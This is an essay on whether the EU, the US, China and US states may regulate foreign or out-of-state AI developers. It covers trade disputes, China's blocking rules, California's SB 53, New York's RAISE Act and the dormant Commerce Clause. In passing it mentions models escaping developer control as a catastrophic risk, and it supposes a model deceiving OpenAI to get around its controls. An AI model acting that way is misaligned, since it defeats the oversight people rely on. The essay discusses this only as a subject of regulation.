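The cost objection depends on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. If a developer follows EU rules everywhere, customers in Ohio pay for a decision made in Brussels, and if other countries copy the rules, the developer must satisfy several regulators who interpret them differently. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by large technology companies, makes this case against the Digital Markets Act. It argues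 that the law is "encouraging copycat digital regulations in other countries" and so could multiply the damage to American firms.

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost came from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which projected in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The estimate relied on a study for the European Commission that put the extra cost of compliance at up to 17% of what a company invests in an AI system.

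Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had worked on that study and said the centre had misused it. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If the share were 10% and all systems cost about the same, the average extra cost would be:

0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of investment

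Even that is too high if some companies already do part of the work. The 31 billion was also an estimate of the cost to Europe, based on a draft that had no rules for general-purpose models, so it is almost no help in estimating what the final Act costs developers or customers in other countries.

The worldwide cost may be small if developers already do the required work or can cheaply make a separate European version. The objection is most serious for training rules and for smaller developers, which spread the same legal bills over fewer sales.

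### What Washington has objected to

The Biden administration mostly argued about the content of the AI Act rather than the EU's right to pass it. In a 2022 paper for European governments, which Euractiv reported that October, it asked for a narrower definition of AI and lighter duties on developers of general-purpose systems. In 2023, according to Bloomberg, the State Department analysed the European Parliament's draft and warned that the rules would favour the largest companies, which could afford to comply, and drive jobs and investment elsewhere. It wanted the EU to regulate risky uses of AI and leave model development largely alone.

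The two governments were also cooperating through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021. They agreed on a joint roadmap for managing AI risks in 2022 and a shared list of terms in 2023, then set up a dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. ITIF considers the council a failure. The council did give officials a place to discuss evaluation methods, but it never led either side to accept the other's tests.

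Under Trump, the US objection became one of principle. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He named two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR.

Later that month, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). He accused foreign governments of exerting "extraterritorial authority over American companies", said their measures "violate American sovereignty" and promised tariffs in response. His examples were digital services taxes, rules for online services and limits on moving data across borders. He also ordered an inquiry into content moderation. He did not mention AI, but the policy covers any foreign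 regulation that could inhibit the growth of US companies, which is broad enough to include the AI Act.

The clearest protest against the AI Act itself came that April. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments, calling the draft Code of Practice excessively burdensome and raising concerns about the whole Act. PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (2025) described the letters as formal diplomatic protests from the State Department. Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped write the Act were already worried about concessions. The Commission published the code anyway, and most of the big American developers signed it.

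Most of the later threats concerned other laws:

- In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies because of EU digital rules. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral among the companies it named.
- In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that were planning digital services taxes, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported.
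- In July, US lawmakers asked for a trade investigation of the Digital Markets and Digital Services Acts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Days later the EU fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump said he would open an investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, added that he was considering a tariff.
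- On 25 November the administration proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods. This followed an investigation of excess manufacturing capacity, according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026), and had nothing directly to do with technology law. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

The AI Act has so far drawn diplomatic protests, while the tariff threats have been about competition law, online content, taxes and factories. The difference may be because the Commission has not yet fined anyone over a general-purpose model. The reaction to the Google fine suggests that a large AI Act fine on an American company would bring a similar threat.

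### China's rules and its objections

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, also apply to foreign companies. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The law firm CMS interprets this to include foreign providers that serve people there. If such a service breaks Chinese law, Article 20 lets regulators take "technical and other measures" against it, according to TAGAlliances, a network of law firms. These measures can include blocking the service. The EU has no firewall like China's, so it relies more on fines and on requiring foreign providers to appoint local representatives.

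Article 7 of the measures also sets conditions on training, requiring providers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. So, on paper, a foreign company serving the Chinese public has to meet Chinese standards for training it did at home. The EU has a similar requirement.

China has issued rules to counter foreign laws that reach into its territory. Rules from January 2021 covered foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued much broader regulations, translated in Xinhua's *Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Under Article 6, officials consider whether a foreign measure breaks international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's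 interests, citizens or companies.

If Chinese officials announce that a foreign measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help carry it out without permission. According to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, Chinese companies harmed by the measure can sue whoever complied with it. The authorities can also order a company to stop complying, and if it refuses, they can fine it or restrict its trade, data transfers and staff travel. The lawyers stress that officials have discretion at each stage and can let a company comply.

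China's regulations do not mention AI, and the first blocking order concerned US sanctions, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But the law firm Fangda Partners notes that the regulations can apply to foreign laws that do not single out China, so they could cover the EU's AI Act. A Chinese company that sells a model in Germany has an obvious connection to the EU, and Beijing would struggle to call ordinary disclosure duties improper under its own test. Beijing would have a better case against an EU demand about a model the company had never released in Europe.

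Chinese diplomacy largely supports the market-access argument. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said countries should respect one another's sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws when providing them with AI products and services". China's 2025 action plan on AI governance also lists respect for sovereignty as a principle. These statements are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's reply to Italy that European law did not apply to it, although DeepSeek is a private company and was not speaking for the government. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) discusses the Act as a matter of European politics and raises no complaint about its effect on Chinese firms.

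### The same practice in Washington and Beijing

Both governments criticise laws that reach abroad but apply such laws themselves. US export controls can cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in a third country if the factory used American technology. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened the wording. A company in Malaysia could have fallen under that rule without selling anything in America, whereas the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only if a model is supplied to the EU.

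China openly claims similar powers. In Article 4 of the 2026 regulations, it claims jurisdiction abroad over conduct with "an appropriate nexus to China". In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value would need licences, but it suspended the rule a month later in a truce with the US. The EU also has a law, dating from 1996, that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions.

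A government's objection to a foreign law can be valid even if its own laws also reach abroad, and the US could reply that its export controls protect national security while the AI Act regulates commerce. But the EU also describes its rules on systemic risk as protection against serious harm. None of these governments rejects extraterritorial law in general, so they disagree about which purposes and which connections to a country justify it.

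### The safety case for reach

Supporters of applying these laws to foreign developers point out that AI accidents and attacks cross borders. In 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Only a few governments host the companies that build the most powerful models. If no other government could regulate those companies, people elsewhere would depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing. That raises the same sovereignty objection in reverse, since Europeans, for example, can't vote in US elections.

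In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that regulators "need access to advanced AI systems before deployment" to check for abilities such as breaking into computer systems. They also called for incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They were arguing for national and international regulation generally and did not defend the AI Act's reach. But unless the company or its home government volunteers this access, a country without frontier developers can hardly get it except by making it a condition of sale.

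Strict rules in one market could help users elsewhere, because a developer that has to investigate a danger for the EU's AI Office can fix it for all its users. Other countries benefit less if the findings stay secret. The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and lets the Commission share confidential material with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators in Brazil or Kenya may therefore learn little beyond what the developer publishes.

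The Act also has gaps as a safety law. The Elcano Royal Institute checked it against nine kinds of malicious use and found that it extensively covers only one, state surveillance and oppression. It covers fraud and cyberattacks in part, and biological weapons only through the general duties on models with systemic risk. The institute says this is partly because other EU laws already ban many of these acts, but a country that copied only the Act would not get those laws.

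Applying these laws to foreign developers can also backfire. A developer facing a costly demand might leave the EU, and the AI Office would lose most of its leverage over the company. Europeans would still face the risks, because a criminal elsewhere could use the model against them. Retaliation could do more harm than the rule prevents, and the American threat against Mistral shows that it could hit Europe's own AI industry. ITIF recommends using the threat of a trade case to force negotiations, which may work on governments that care more about exports than AI.

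These risks are a reason to require only a few important things, such as test results, incident reports and access to the most capable models. Developers are unlikely to give up the European market over those. A long list of less important duties would give them more reasons to leave and give the US government more to object to.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty could reduce the need for one government to regulate another's companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to ensure that their public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes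 national defence and some research.

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives states much more freedom over how they treat other private companies. According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), states must address the risks these companies create, but can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Each state must declare its choice. The organisation's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had argued that the convention should cover private actors, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises its unclear scope.

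The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the US, the UK, Canada, Japan and the EU. China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026, and it was not in force. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count toward those three.

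Even in force, the convention would not replace market-access rules. Its explanatory report says that it "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. The convention binds states and creates no regulator that could demand documents from developers or fine them. If the US ratified it, the government could meet its obligations concerning private developers largely through voluntary measures, and a company in Texas would owe nothing new to users in Portugal. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, so applying them to companies in the EU depends on a law whose reach other governments dispute.

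## May a US state regulate AI developers outside it?

American states disagree about how far their AI laws should reach, much as countries do, but a federal court can strike down a state law that goes too far, and Congress can replace it with a federal one. California may clearly regulate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have their headquarters there. The dispute is over whether it may also regulate developers based elsewhere, including Microsoft and Amazon in Washington state and developers abroad.

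### What California and New York require

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

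Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, protect whistleblowers and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident, for example through a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the emergency office, normally every three months, on the risks of using models internally.

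The penalties apply only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. The EU's cap for a company of similar size is about 3% of revenue.

None of the definitions mentions California. Read literally, SB 53 covers a company in Texas from the day it starts training a large enough model there, even if it never has a Californian customer. A court might infer a geographic limit, because California's courts presume that the legislature does not intend to regulate conduct outside the state.

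SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had no such link either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the definitions in two versions of the bill. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to build in a way to shut it down, and the bill would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the veto, an expert group convened by Newsom recommended transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how SB 53's sponsor built on the group's report.

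New York's RAISE Act takes most of its definitions from SB 53 but adds a territorial limit. The amended text, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires large developers to register and share the cost of supervision, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

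A single customer in Buffalo may be enough to bring a model under New York's law. A Texan company that runs its model on its own servers can avoid the law by refusing New York customers. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to avoid it, because it cannot stop New Yorkers from running the model, which is then arguably "operating" in the state. California's SB 53, as worded, does not let a developer avoid the law by refusing customers in California.

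### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not burden such commerce too heavily even when Congress has done nothing, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) sets out the tests that courts have used:

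- **Discrimination.** A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, unless it has a legitimate purpose that it cannot achieve in another reasonable way.
- **Extraterritorial control.** A state may not regulate commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce has effects inside them.
- **The *Pike* balance.** A law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The name comes from a 1970 case about where a company could pack Arizona cantaloupes.

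The most important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans selling pork in the state if the pig's mother was kept in a very small stall, even if the farm is elsewhere. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Pork producers estimated that complying would raise farm costs by 9.2%.

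The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that any state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out, in the opinion published by FindLaw, that many state laws, including income taxes and environmental rules, change what people do in other states. The older cases the producers relied on concerned states that had tried to control prices elsewhere to protect local sellers.

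In applying the *Pike* test, the justices disagreed about whether the producers had described a substantial burden on interstate commerce and whether a judge can weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

| Justices | Substantial burden? | Can judges weigh it here? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
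| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let it continue |

California won by five votes to four, although five justices saw a substantial burden on interstate commerce and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. The Congressional Research Service concludes that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will apply *Pike*. I think that goes too far, because Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose vote California needed, wrote that failing to allege discrimination does not doom a claim.

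The Court also kept part of the extraterritoriality principle. In a footnote, it discussed *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law that let state officials review company takeovers even when the whole deal took place elsewhere. The Court said this law directly regulated transactions by "those with no connection to the State", and noted that some scholars think the case is about the territorial limits of state power. Proposition 12 was different because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

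Lower courts still use the principle, and *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Badger, 2025) describes its "persistence" after *Ross*. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law that barred large price increases for generic drugs, because the law controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside Minnesota.

### How SB 53 does on each test

A discrimination claim against SB 53 would almost certainly fail. The law applies the same thresholds to everyone, and the companies it burdens most are Californian.

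The strength of the extraterritoriality claim depends on who brings it. Microsoft sells AI services to Californians, so it can hardly claim to have no connection to the state. The Texan company with no Californian customers has a strong case, because the footnote in *Ross* describes its position almost exactly. But it would risk a penalty only if it earned more than $500 million a year, and few frontier developers are likely to earn that much without selling in California, the largest state economy. If such a company sued and won, a court could exempt it and leave the rest of SB 53 in force, since the law provides for this.

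On the *Pike* test, SB 53's burden looks small next to Proposition 12's. Pork producers expected to spend around 300 million dollars rebuilding their barns, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to write and publish documents. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. But California can also penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company has promised to hold back a model above some level of risk and then releases it anyway, the state can take it to court, even if it made that decision in Seattle. The company can change the promise, but it has to publish its reasons within 30 days.

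SB 53's benefit is easier to weigh than the one in *Ross*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought judges could not compare farmers' costs with a moral interest in how pigs live, but preventing deaths and property damage is the ordinary purpose of safety law. A challenger to SB 53 might therefore persuade her to weigh the benefit against the burden, and then lose because the burden is light. California's case is weak on evidence, because nobody has shown how much published frameworks and incident reports reduce the chance of a catastrophe, though *Pike* requires courts to weigh only a law's "putative" benefits.

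Several states' laws together could be a heavier burden than any one of them. The justices in *Ross* did not say how courts should treat conflicting state laws. So far California and New York have mostly avoided the problem by using nearly the same text, and a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. State laws would directly conflict only if one state forbade what another required.

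### The case against state rules on training

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, accepts that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders. But it argues that only Congress should regulate how developers build models, because they build them for a national market. It considers state laws on model development vulnerable under *Pike*, because their costs fall across the country, especially on start-ups without large legal departments, while the benefits to the state that passed them are speculative.

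Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, puts more weight on self-government. He applies the lobster fishermen's complaint to people in Ohio, and adds that California's rules on training leave Ohio's legislature less freedom to choose differently. Justice Brett Kavanaugh similarly criticised a "California knows best" philosophy when discussing pork rules in his separate opinion in *Ross*. Gorsuch replied that this reasoning would give voters in small states more power than voters in large ones.

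The point about start-ups is much stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53. SB 53 requires a start-up that trains a model above the threshold to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the start-up does not need a safety framework and faces no civil penalty under the law's transparency rules. Frazier's argument applies to SB 53 as much as to a stricter law, because it does not depend on the size of the burden.

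Defenders of state internet laws reply that companies can now tell where their users are and treat them accordingly. In the 1990s a website's operator knew little about who was reading it, so one state's rule could easily end up applying to everyone. Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, both law professors, argue that geolocation has largely solved this problem because a site can apply Utah's rules to people in Utah at modest cost. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, in the Texas Law Review, argues that *Ross* bears significantly on state internet laws, although it was not an internet case.

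A company can follow a state's deployment rules in that state alone, for example by showing a required warning only to Californians. Rules on training and safety tests, as in the EU, apply to the whole model. A company can use geolocation to keep its product out of a state, but not to limit a training rule's effects to that state.

Whether a company can avoid a state's law by staying out of the state matters legally. Gorsuch thought Proposition 12 tolerable partly because farmers could change all their barns, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. A rule about training largely removes the second option. New York's law still leaves the third, at least for companies that control access to their models. SB 53, as worded, leaves neither option, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model and remains one even after it turns off every Californian account.

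I don't think this makes SB 53 invalid for companies that sell in California, since the state could have imposed the same duties as a condition of sale. But it makes the law harder to defend than necessary, and California's legislature could fix most of the problem by copying the sentence on scope in New York's law.

The Supreme Court has also held that state laws affecting foreign trade may not prevent the federal government from speaking "with one voice" to other countries. A Chinese developer or the Justice Department could therefore raise an objection to SB 53 that a Texan company could not.

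### xAI v. Weiser

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers of systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the companies using those systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In April 2026, before the law took effect, xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, arguing among other things that Colorado was regulating how companies outside the state develop their models.

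The Justice Department joined the case later that month on a different ground. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it made companies guard against unintended differences between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity. The court granted a stay, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that relies more on telling people when AI is used in decisions about them. The court had not yet ruled on extraterritoriality when the new law removed most of what xAI had challenged.

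The department may have avoided the commerce argument because of *Ross*, or because Colorado's law gave it a better one. It could not use that better argument against SB 53, which has no provisions on discrimination. It would probably have to rely on interstate commerce, foreign affairs or the free speech rights of companies that must publish reports.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. Only California's Attorney General can sue to enforce the law, so outside groups cannot take such complaints to court themselves. The law also requires developers to report only some incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face in July probably did not qualify, since nobody was hurt, unless the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in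 a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

### Congress and the White House

Congress can end the constitutional argument by passing a federal law that overrides, or preempts, the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Newsom signalled when he signed it that California should revisit the law if Congress sets national standards.

Republicans tried in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, without setting a federal standard to replace them. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

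President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also set up a litigation team in the Justice Department and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they consider onerous. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act could conflict with these efforts.

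But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Agencies can preempt state rules only with powers Congress has given them, and no federal statute gives any agency general authority over AI models. The president can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows. If the litigation team sues California over interstate commerce, it will face the same precedents a private company would, including *Ross*. The order may still work as a threat, since a small state could decide an AI law isn't worth a lawsuit and a fight over its federal broadband funding.

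Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the main compromise proposal, a draft bill, in June 2026. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Its scope is close to a16z's distinction between building models and using them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be suspended, while many state rules on chatbots or hiring software would probably survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three years is a long time in this field, and if the federal rules are weak,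 the most capable models of that period would face less oversight than today's do.

The draft did not become law before the midterms. In September a few senators were still working on AI legislation, but *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

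Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump could still veto a bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Democrats are unlikely to give up California's SB 53 in exchange for weak federal rules, and Trump is unlikely to sign strong ones. Unless they compromise, New York's law will take effect on 1 January, alongside the California law already in force, and the courts will decide the limits on both.
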